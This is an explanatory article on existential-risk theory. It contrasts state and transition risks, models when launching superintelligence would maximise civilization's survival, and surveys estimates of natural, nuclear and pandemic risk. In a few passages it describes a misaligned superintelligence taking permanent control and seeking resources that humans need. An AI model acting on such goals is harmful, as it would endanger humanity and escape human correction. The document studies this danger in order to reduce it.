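# State risks versus transition risks in deciding when to build advanced AI

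## State risks and transition risks

A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates with the time spent there. For a species that lives on a single planet, asteroids are a state risk. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition. Researchers who study existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's whole long-term future, use the distinction to think about when to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence that worked as its builders hoped could end many of today's state risks, but one that did not could kill everyone or take control permanently. Anyone who wants civilization to last therefore has reasons both to build it soon and to delay.

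The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called transition risk "step risk". The philosopher Toby Ord took it up in *The Precipice* (2020), using the term "transition risk". *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, credits Bostrom with the idea but points to a few earlier mentions, including one by Nick Beckstead in 2013.

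Bostrom compares a state risk to a soldier keeping his head above a parapet, where a sniper is more likely to hit him the longer he stays up. He compares a transition risk to a soldier crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom thought that creating superintelligence might resemble crossing the minefield if the AI became superintelligent quickly. Preparations made beforehand would then affect the risk, but it would hardly matter whether the transition took milliseconds or hours.

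### How the two kinds add up

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that it stays constant at λ. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − λ, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself T times, which for small λ is very nearly exp(−λT). The chance that the catastrophe has struck by then is therefore

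1 − exp(−λT).

If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and the wait is 100 years, the cumulative risk λT is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. The chance is slightly below 10% because a civilization can end only once. Over a thousand years at the same rate, it rises to 63%. *What is existential security*, a post on Ord's ideas, points out that any constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain. Ord's remedy is to reach a condition in which the risk is low and stays low.

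Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017) is a short exercise in applying the statistics of lifespans to the human species. It gives a mathematical version of that remedy, in which humanity can survive indefinitely if the hazard falls fast enough. If the 0.1% annual risk in the example halves every century, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on. This sum never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of surviving forever is about 82%.

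In the same calculation, a transition risk applies only once. If a launch has a 10% chance of ending civilization, it multiplies the chance of surviving to any later date by 0.9. On a logarithmic graph of that chance over time, a constant state risk is a straight line sloping downwards and a transition risk is a vertical drop. Sandberg notes that the timing of the drop does not affect the chance of surviving to a given date after it, as long as neither the size of the drop nor the hazard afterwards depends on the timing.

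The size of a transition risk may still depend on the date. Sandberg names three things that could change it: the size of the population, the order in which technologies arrive, and an overhang, which is a stock of hardware or algorithms that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. If a risky step would leave state risks as they were, people may want to put it off forever. If it would lower them, people should want it early, unless going early makes the step more dangerous, as there is good reason to think it would with superintelligence.

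### Catastrophes with and without a way back

All of this depends on which catastrophes count as final. An absorbing catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent loss of human control, cannot be reversed. (In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave.) A recoverable catastrophe may kill very many people but leaves civilization able to rebuild.

Ord draws the line in nearly the same place. *The Precipice* covers extinction, unrecoverable collapse and a world locked into some failed condition, but excludes lesser disasters, including new dark ages. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples that don't involve extinction: survivors reduced forever to foraging in a ruined environment, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a theoretical study of technology and survival, Trammell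 and Aschenbrenner (2025) similarly call a catastrophe existential if it kills everyone or permanently reduces the world's welfare to about zero.

The value of λ depends on whether it counts all great disasters or only those that cause extinction. Sandberg's simplest model multiplies the rate of disasters by the chance that a disaster kills the whole population. If a great disaster struck once a century on average and one in ten left no survivors, the hazard rate would be 1% a year for disasters and 0.1% for extinction. Using the disaster rate as the extinction rate would make the case for hurrying look ten times stronger than it is. The danger of a delay therefore depends partly on the chance that civilization could recover from a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic.

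### Asteroids, bombs and AI

Bostrom imagines the world's technology frozen at its current level and considers how likely a catastrophe would then be. This gives a practical test for telling the two kinds of risk apart, since the dangers that would keep accumulating if all change stopped are state risks.

Asteroids clearly pose a state risk, because the chance of an impact adds up over time even if nobody does anything. In the EA Forum entry's example, a large asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless somebody learns to deflect it.

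The first nuclear test, in July 1945, was the opposite case. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had earlier discussed whether a fusion reaction might spread through the atmosphere and burn it. *Don’t Worry*, a post on early fears of chain reactions, points to the well-known report on the problem by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. Whatever risk there was came with the explosion and ended with it. Better calculations beforehand could have told the physicists more about that risk, but once they detonated the bomb, how long the explosion lasted made no difference to it.

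The atomic bomb also created a lasting risk of nuclear war. Bostrom lists this as a state risk because, once several countries had nuclear arsenals, every further year brought another chance of war between them. That risk has now lasted for decades, while the transition risk from the same research program lasted moments.

Knowing that people caused a risk is not enough to tell whether it is a state risk or a transition risk, which counts against one inference in the EA Forum entry. According to the entry, natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made risks tend to be transition risks, so most of the danger must come from transitions, because the man-made share of the total is much larger. But nuclear war and climate change are man-made, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) puts both among the dangers that mount with time. Engineered pandemics could also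 be a state risk, because if many people acquire the means to make a dangerous pathogen, the danger does not pass when the first of them acquires it.

AI fits the distinction between state and transition risks less neatly if it arrives through several launches instead of one. Suppose that developers approach superintelligence through ten successive systems, each with a 1% chance of causing an absorbing catastrophe on release. The combined chance is about 9.6%, and if developers release one system a year, the risk accumulates just as a state risk of 1% a year would. The freezing test still distinguishes the two, because this risk stops accumulating if the releases stop, whereas the risk from asteroids does not. Systems already in use would remain dangerous, for instance because people could misuse them, and that part of the danger is a state risk. Treating AI as a single launch with a single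 probability of catastrophe is therefore a simplification. It is most accurate if most of the danger lies in one jump, after which humans could no longer correct a mistake.

A launch could also go well but leave a lasting danger, as the atomic bomb did. McAleese expects total existential risk to stop rising soon after the first superintelligence appears, because either the catastrophe has happened or the AI can prevent all others. This leaves out some intermediate outcomes. For example, the first superintelligence might serve its owners faithfully while rivals build their own with less care. McAleese describes a similar situation when discussing overhangs, in which computers become so cheap and powerful that anyone could make a superintelligence at home, and the world might face a very high state risk. The gain from a launch is therefore the hazard it removes minus any hazard it creates.

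The relevant quantity for the decision about AI is therefore the background hazard, λ, which is the hazard rate, before superintelligence exists, from everything that successful superintelligence might prevent. It excludes dangers that would persist whether or not anyone built superintelligence, but includes some transition risks. For example, the invention of self-replicating nanotechnology would be a transition, but nobody knows when it would happen, and every year without superintelligence is another year in which it might come first. Averaged over the possible dates, a sudden drop in the survival curve becomes a gradual decline. McAleese considers these other technologies a much stronger reason for speed than nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, whose combined risk of an existential catastrophe is very low by Ord's estimates.

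### The dilemma in four premises

Until other goals come in, the goal is the long-run survival of civilization, that is, the highest possible chance that no absorbing catastrophe ever happens. People who put more weight on those alive today may want a different launch date. Given the goal of survival, the dilemma about timing rests on four claims:

1. The present is not safe.
2. Successful superintelligence would make it safer.
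3. Launching superintelligence is itself dangerous.
4. Waiting makes the launch safer.

If the present were perfectly safe, delay would not lower the chance of survival, and developers could wait until they were as sure of their work as they would ever be. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that many economic models of dangerous technology assume that a world without further progress is safe, and that this assumption fails as soon as one risky technology exists. It is harder to say how large the existing risk is. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an existential catastrophe within a decade seemed very unlikely if technology were frozen.

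*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, records an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a trace of a civilization spreading among them, so at least one stage between a bare star and such a civilization must be extremely hard to pass. If that stage is still ahead of us, something usually destroys civilizations like ours. Runaway AI is probably not the cause, since an AI that colonized space would be as visible as its makers. That leaves other dangers, perhaps unknown ones, that come before AI. The argument has a large gap, because the hard stage may be far in the past, at the origin of life for instance, and the case for placing it in the future rests on a disputed way of reasoning from one's own existence. The argument is a reason to be less confident that the hazard is low, but estimates of λ, and of the share of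 it that is truly absorbing, have to come from evidence about particular dangers.

Bostrom expected superintelligence to make the world safer by devising defenses against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and by making fewer mistakes than people do with new technologies. If it left a single power in charge of the world, wars and arms races would end too. Superintelligence could also reduce the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way around, so it is better for superintelligence to come first if everything else is equal. McAleese goes further and argues that an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals fit with ours, would by definition end all other risks. This doesn't follow from the definition, because ending the risk of nuclear war takes more than intelligence. It also takes authority over the people who own the weapons, or at least their consent. AI might also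 become dangerous years before it can end any other risk, and the length of that period affects how much an early start would gain.

The launch risk, p, is the chance that launching superintelligence at a given date causes an absorbing catastrophe. If it were zero, waiting would not improve humanity's chances of survival. McAleese guessed that it would have been 50% for a launch in 2022, and repeats several of Bostrom's reasons for the danger. A system can be highly intelligent without having good goals, and many different goals would give it a motive to gather resources that humans need. A harmful superintelligence is also easier to build than a safe one, because its makers have to solve only the problem of intelligence. In the interview with Fitch, Ord compared the position humanity could be in with that of chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans because humans think better. Ord added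 that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe the way they usually learn from failure, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

Whether waiting makes the launch safer is the hardest of the four to settle. Bostrom saw that the case for an early date assumes a constant launch risk, and he gave two reasons to expect the risk to fall. Researchers would have longer to learn how to control such systems, and humanity might become more cooperative and better at reasoning. McAleese estimated that a year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, but admits this is a rough guess. If the risk starts at 50%, that is a proportional fall of 2% in the first year, and this proportional figure is the rate of safety progress, s. Delay could also raise the risk. War might destroy cooperation between the powers, or cheaper hardware might bring in more competitors,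 some with no safety staff. Each year of delay also adds background hazard, so waiting reduces the total risk only if the launch risk falls fast enough to make up for it.

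## When waiting raises the chance of survival

Binder (2021) models how fast the launch risk must fall for waiting to be worthwhile, which gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls this a "minimalist timing model". Civilization faces a constant background hazard λ until superintelligence exists. Developers can launch at any time, and the launch either causes a catastrophe that civilization never recovers from, with probability p, or ends all further risk. Only the chance of success counts, so the number of years of ordinary life before the launch makes no difference.

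### The break-even risk

If developers launch after t years, civilization first has to last that long and then survive the launch. The chance of both is

exp(−λt) × (1 − p(t)),

where p(t) is the launch risk at that date. Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the proportion λ, but if the launch risk is falling, it also raises the second. For example, if the launch risk falls from 20% to 18% in a year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 82%, which is a relative gain of 2.5%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, that gain is 25 times the loss.

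To find the point where gain and loss are equal, take the logarithm of the product and differentiate it. The result is −λ − p′(t)/(1 − p(t)), where p′(t) is the rate of change of the launch risk and is negative when the risk is falling. Waiting therefore helps as long as

−p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) > λ.

The left side is the relative gain in launch safety per year.

Now suppose that the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady proportional rate s, so that p(t) = p₀exp(−st). Then −p′ equals sp, and the condition becomes sp > λ(1 − p), or p > λ/(λ + s). The break-even risk is therefore

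λ/(λ + s).

If the initial launch risk p₀ is above the break-even risk, developers should wait ln(p₀(λ + s)/λ)/s years, until the risk falls to the break-even level, and then launch. Otherwise they should launch at once.

Waiting does not always help when s, the proportional rate at which launch risk falls, is greater than λ, the background hazard. At a launch risk of 20%, the chance of a safe launch is 80%, four times the risk, so a proportional fall of s in the risk raises the chance of a safe launch by a proportion of only s/4. Delay therefore helps only if s is more than four times λ. At a launch risk of 1%, s has to be more than 99 times λ.

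The table gives the best launch date for several combinations. The launch risk starts at 20% in all of them, so launching immediately would succeed 80% of the time.

| Background hazard per year | Rate of safety progress per year | Break-even risk | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 18 years | 98% |
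| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% or less | 20% or more | none | 80% |

With a hazard of 0.1% and safety progress of 10%, the long wait adds 16 percentage points to the chance of success. About three quarters of the remaining danger comes from the wait and a quarter from the launch. If the hazard is 1%, the best delay adds just four points.

Getting the date wrong also lowers the chance of success much more when the hazard is high. At 0.1%, launching after 15 years and launching after 60 years both give a 94% chance of success, two points below the best. At 1%, waiting 20 years is already slightly worse than launching at once. No research program could justify waiting more than about 22 years at 1%, because by then the background hazard alone would have lowered the chance of success by 20 points, the most that a perfectly safe launch could add. At 0.1%, the same limit is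 223 years.

The longest waits in the table occur when progress is slow but still useful. Bostrom found the same pattern in a version of the model that counts individual lifespans. An early launch is favored both when progress is very fast, because the launch soon becomes safe, and when it is very slow, because waiting is pointless.

### Weakening the assumptions

Superintelligence might lower the background hazard without ending it. Call the hazard after a successful launch λ₁, and pick a date T years from now, later than any launch under consideration. The chance of surviving until then is

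exp(−λt) × (1 − p(t)) × exp(−λ₁(T − t)),

which equals exp(−λ₁T) × exp(−(λ − λ₁)t) × (1 − p(t)). The first factor is the same for every launch date, so it has no effect on the choice. The rest is the original formula with λ − λ₁ in place of λ, and the break-even risk becomes (λ − λ₁)/(λ − λ₁ + s). The fixed date is necessary because any constant hazard brings the chance of surviving forever down to zero.

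If superintelligence cut a 1% hazard to 0.5%, for example, the break-even risk would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%, and the best wait would grow from 8 years to 14. If it left the hazard unchanged, there would be no reason to launch for the sake of survival. People who think superintelligence could cure diseases but not stop wars should therefore accept much less launch risk than people who expect it to do both.

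The formula also depends on steady safety progress. If progress stopped for good, s would be zero and the break-even risk would be 100%, so launching at once would be better than waiting, however dangerous the launch. This follows from assuming a constant hazard, under which a civilization that never launches is certain to perish eventually. The conclusion fails if the world can become safe in some other way. In the earlier example of a 0.1% hazard that halves every century, civilization has an 82% chance of lasting forever without superintelligence, slightly better than the 80% chance it would have with a launch whose risk stayed at 20%.

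The rule can give the wrong answer during a temporary stall, because it compares launching now only with launching a little later. Suppose that safety progress stops for some years at a launch risk of 20% and then resumes at 10% a year. Each year of waiting during the stall only adds danger, but waiting may still be worthwhile because of the progress that follows. The longest stall worth waiting out is about five years if the hazard is 1%, and 183 years if it is 0.1%. Developers would not know how long a stall would last, so they would have to act on a guess.

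A changing background hazard causes the same difficulty. The rule uses the current hazard, since past danger is no longer relevant, but the best launch date depends on future hazards. Suppose a crisis has raised the hazard to 3% a year for five years, after which it will drop to 0.1%. The break-even risk is now 23%, so launching at a 20% risk seems acceptable. But waiting out the crisis and launching after 30 years would give an 83% chance of success, against 80% for launching now. A hazard that is about to rise is a reason to launch earlier than today's hazard alone would suggest.

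Some launch risk may remain however long researchers work. If the risk falls towards a floor f, the break-even risk is f + (1 − f)λ/(λ + s). With a floor of 5%, a hazard of 0.1% and safety progress of 10%, developers should launch when the risk reaches 5.9%, after 28 years, which gives a 91% chance of success. The floor lowers the chance of success but shortens the wait slightly, because research can reduce only the risk above the floor. Developers who waited for the risk to reach 1% would never launch, since it cannot fall below 5%.

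The assumption of a single launch is the hardest part of the model to defend. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, spreads the danger over a period in which AI gradually improves, and derives a more general condition. A month's pause lowers the total risk if mA > w, where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the proportion by which a month of safety research reduces it, and w is the hazard per month from the AI systems already in use. In Binder's model, all of A comes from the launch, and λ takes the place of w. If the research does not reduce the hazard ahead, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure to w.

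The two sides of Gan's condition change as AI improves, because more of the danger has passed and the systems in use are more dangerous. Gan applies the condition to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Pausing for a month, with safety research at its usual level, lowers the risk if the pause comes early but raises it from about month 16 onward. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so these figures illustrate the condition and are not forecasts.

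### Actors who fear for their own survival

So far λ has been the hazard to civilization. A government may care mainly about its own survival, and it faces dangers that humanity would outlive, such as conquest or a limited nuclear attack. Its λ is therefore higher. If it cares only about its own survival, it should accept a higher launch risk.

A government might estimate its own hazard at 1% a year when humanity's is 0.1%. If safety research cuts the risk of launching AI by 10% a year, the government would launch once that risk fell to 9.1%, whereas humanity would do best to wait until it fell to 1.0%. With a starting launch risk of 20%, the government would launch after 8 years instead of 30, and humanity's chance of success would be 90% instead of 96%. The government can launch too early even if it judges the danger correctly and nobody disagrees about how fast safety research is advancing.

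Binder concluded from this that safety research can lead a government to launch too early. Suppose the launch risk is 12%, so the government is still waiting, and researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8%. The government now launches immediately, at eight times the risk that would be best for humanity. Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safety improvement by behaving more dangerously.

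Whether the technique has made things worse depends on what would have happened without it. At 10% a year, the launch risk would have fallen from 12% to 9.1% in under three years, and the government would have launched then. That risk is higher than 8%, so in this case the technique helped. But if an unexpected peace settlement had removed the threat to the government after two years, the launch risk would still have been 9.8% and the government would not yet have launched. With its own hazard down to 0.1%, it would then have waited until the launch risk reached 1%. Humanity's total risk, including the 25-year wait, would have been about 3%, and publishing the technique would have raised it to 8%. A technique that cut the launch risk straight to 1% would have lowered the total. A partial advance can therefore do harm if the actor would otherwise have waited until the launch was much safer.

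The effect of a safety advance also depends on whether it lowers the launch risk once or makes it fall faster. The starting risk p₀ does not appear in the break-even formula, so a one-off improvement that leaves the risk above the threshold only brings the launch forward, and the government still launches at a risk of 9.1%. Doubling the rate of safety progress to 20% lowers the threshold to 4.8%, because each year of waiting then removes a larger share of the risk.

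Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar contrast in a model of two competing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, and a disaster would end the profits of both. A lower hazard makes it more likely that both race, while faster safety progress favors holding back. However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

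Risk compensation can occur even when a lab has no rival. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the EA Forum, considers a single lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, given the amount of safety work others have done, S. The system is safe with probability exp(−C/S). If it is safe, the lab gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying no AI if S is less than k.

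If k is zero, the lab raises C in proportion to S, and the chance of survival stays at 37% regardless of the amount of safety work. If k is positive, which is presumably more common, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With k = 1, the lab deploys nothing at S = 1, so survival is certain. The chance of survival falls to 61% at S = 2 and 47% at S = 4. These results depend on the formula for safety, and the post leaves open whether the effect is large for AI.

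One commenter on the post replied that risk compensation needs "meaningful restraint". Developers already going as fast as they can have no caution to give up, so making their systems safer is simply good. The author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this might change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The commenter added that much safety research helps different groups agree on how dangerous AI is, which makes the most optimistic of them less likely to press ahead alone.

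Models with several competitors lead to much the same condition. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if states are not yet deploying them. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance* describes an interactive model of competing AI companies, in which small safety improvements may likewise make companies more reckless if they are already fairly cautious, and only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help. Companies that are not cautious respond by becoming safer.

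Competition can make a developer impatient even if it is in no danger of being destroyed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize. Under a rule that bound all three, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would wait the extra month only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points, partly because it counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, but mostly because a month's lead improves its chance of winning. Gan set the strength of the competition so that each lab would spend half its computing power on capability research, so the 8.3-point figure is not a measurement of real labs.

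In this model, labs respond to more productive safety research by going faster, but this risk compensation cancels only part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, the extra speed cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Safety research was still worth doing, though a limit on speed would have kept more of its benefit.

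*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and found that being behind drove unsafe choices. A game cannot show how governments would behave with their survival at stake, but the result fits the idea that an actor's position in a race affects how much danger it will accept.

### McAleese's numbers

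McAleese's 2022 paper was an early attempt to estimate both how much risk a delay would add and how much it would remove. It used Ord's estimates to put the combined existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics at about 0.003% a year. McAleese expected alignment research to reduce the risk of launching advanced AI by one percentage point a year, which is about 300 times as large. If these state risks were the only other danger, even a thousand-year delay would add little risk.

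Engineered pandemics and other dangerous technologies could weaken the case for waiting. Ord's estimates of the existential risk from them combine to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that hurrying might reduce total risk if the danger from other technologies was greater than the danger from AI, or was growing.

Under Binder's rule, the decision depends on how much each risk changes during a year's delay, so comparing the two totals is misleading. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is a hazard of about 0.08% a year, far less than the one-point annual fall in launch risk. Even if all of it came in the next ten years, the hazard would be about 0.8% a year, and waiting would still help.

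McAleese's threshold for hurrying, a background risk of about 1% a year, is too low on the paper's own figures. If a year's delay cuts the launch risk from 50% to 49%, the chance of a safe launch rises from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. The delay therefore helps if the background risk is below about 2% a year. The threshold is 2% rather than 1% because half of the civilizations that a background catastrophe would destroy would have been lost in the launch anyway.

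How long to wait depends on the assumed path of the launch risk over time. McAleese assumed that the risk would fall in a straight line, reaching zero after 50 years. With the background risks above, the best choice is to wait the full 50 years, which gives a 96% chance of success. If the risk instead falls by 2% of its remaining level each year, the first year's reduction is the same, but the best wait is about 124 years and the chance of success is 86%. McAleese expected diminishing returns to eventually make further delay a mistake, but the straight-line assumption does not account for them.

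McAleese preferred to change the order in which technologies arrive. Launching superintelligence first would make its help available when the other dangerous technologies arrived, but would leave less time for alignment research. Slowing those technologies and speeding up protective ones would not shorten that time. In Binder's terms, it would lower λ while the launch risk kept falling, so developers would face less danger while they waited for a safer launch.

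Several of McAleese's inputs are now out of date. The paper used GPT-3 as an example of a recent system and judged such systems too limited to be a significant existential risk. Three of its four forecasts put the median date for human-level or similarly transformative AI at 2040 or 2041, and the fourth put it at 2066, which seemed to leave almost two decades or more for research. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and that the leaders of other American AI companies soon supported the idea.

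The 50% launch risk was a guess about a system built in 2022, when researchers had done little work on alignment. At McAleese's rate of progress, it would fall to 46% by 2026, but that rate was also a guess, and both the number of researchers and the systems they study have changed since. The conclusion about state risks is more robust. Even if those risks were a hundred times larger than Ord estimated, they would add only about 0.3% a year, too little to justify hurrying a launch with a 50% risk that was falling by a percentage point a year.

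## How large the background risks are

McAleese took the background hazard from a table in Ord's *The Precipice*. Other researchers have estimated parts of it from fossils, surveys and a forecasting tournament. The estimates here exclude AI risk and separate extinction from mass death.

### Natural risks

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to work out how high the natural extinction rate could be. This method works even though there are no past human extinctions to count, and it covers natural hazards that scientists have not discovered, which adding up the known ones would miss.

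If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, a high risk makes long survival very unlikely. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. Their chance of lasting that long would have been one in ten at a risk of one in 87,000 a year, and about one in a million at a risk of one in 14,000. The true risk is therefore probably below one in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below one in 14,000. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about two million years old, and using its age instead lowers the first bound tenfold, to one in 870,000 a year.

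Ord gave a simpler version of the argument in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). The natural risk can't be as high as 1% a century, because humans would have had to survive 2,000 such centuries in a row. The chance of that is about one in 500 million.

One objection is that only a species that has survived for a long time can learn to date its own fossils, so its record might look safe even if the hazard were high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. In the simplest model, science is equally likely to arrive in any year. Even if it takes billions of years on average, the upper bounds on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two. If species like ours usually died out within a thousand years, the few that developed science would have done so within about a thousand years,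 and their scientists would see a short record. Our record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of a low rate.

The argument fails if science could not have appeared until humans had existed for nearly 200,000 years. Any species with scientists would then have a long record of survival, however high its risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed delay is implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Evidence from other species and from geology also points to a low extinction rate. Asteroids at least five kilometers wide hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

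The tightest bound, one in 870,000 a year, is less secure because a genus can outlive many of its species. One estimate of the extinction rate for typical mammal species is 1.8 per million years, or about one in 560,000 a year, which is slightly above that bound. The difference hardly matters for the timing of AI, since even a risk of one in 14,000 is only 0.007% a year.

The method works only for hazards that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and using 81 years instead of 200,000 in the same formula gives a bound of 2.8% a year, which is far too loose to be useful. For a technology invented last year, the formula would rule out almost no level of risk. Modern conditions can also make natural hazards worse. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for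 a nuclear attack.

### Nuclear war

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. The United States used two atomic bombs in 1945, and no country has used one in war since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes how participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed about whether to count these as two events, one, or none because they happened during a world war. For an event that has never happened, some used the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of years observed to get an upper limit on the annual rate. For the 77 years up to the tournament, that limit is about 4% a year. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

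Near misses suggest that the risk of nuclear war has not been negligible. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged correctly that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Governments may be keeping other incidents secret. Some forecasters tried to count the near misses and guess how likely each was to have ended in war. If there were ten in 80 years, each with a one in ten chance of war, the risk would be about 1.2% a year. If each had a one in a hundred chance, it would be about 0.12%. We can't tell from the historical record which guess is better.

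Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used Kennedy's odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to compare nuclear and natural risk. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been at least 0.03%, more than 250 times their tightest bound on the annual natural risk. But the crisis was exceptional, and averaging that year's risk over 81 years gives about 0.0004% a year, only three or four times the natural bound.

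*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, covered 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting near-term events. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Such opinions can change a lot. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that is only weak evidence against a 20% forecast.

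The experts surveyed in 2024 expected the risk of a nuclear catastrophe to change with events. They gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. They also thought that six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk. Such policies would make waiting for a safer AI launch less dangerous, but the median expert gave the communications network only a 15% chance of being built.

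In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since his book *The Precipice*. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and funding for work on arms reduction had collapsed. However, he said there was no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risk of extinction directly. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams and tried to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and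 a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. The median nuclear expert gave 8% and 0.55%.

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and a factor of seven for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, than about the chance of war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Researchers have never been able to test nuclear winter models against a real nuclear war, and it is unclear how well soot from volcanoes stands in for soot from cities. Many participants also thought that some people would survive in the Southern Hemisphere or on remote islands. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe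 would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

Natural pandemics have a longer historical record. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that tournament teams most often estimated that epidemics killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of another by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. The median forecasts were much lower, at just under 4% among superforecasters and 8% among biorisk experts.

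Most participants thought vaccines, antibiotics and better public health had reduced the danger. One team added that many of the worst epidemics had struck people with no previous exposure to the disease, as when smallpox reached the Americas. Because the world is now so connected, a disaster on that scale would probably require a new pathogen. But travel would spread a new pathogen faster, and older populations are more vulnerable.

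Superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% to a natural pandemic killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the experts gave 0.85%. For a natural pandemic causing human extinction by then, the medians were 0.0018% among superforecasters and 0.01% among the experts.

The groups disagreed far more about engineered pathogens. Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of extinction, while the experts gave 3% and 1%. Most teams expected technology to let more people make a dangerous pathogen. Many participants replied that states have little reason to use a weapon they can't aim, though that matters less to a group that wants to kill everyone.

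The experts' hundredfold higher estimate of extinction has weak support. Only seven biological experts completed the final survey, and the organizers had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk. Participants did not debate these questions, because the organizers feared discussion might produce dangerous ideas. The experts' other answers are also hard to reconcile with a high risk. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Williams suggests they may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or may have been thinking of causes the questions left out.

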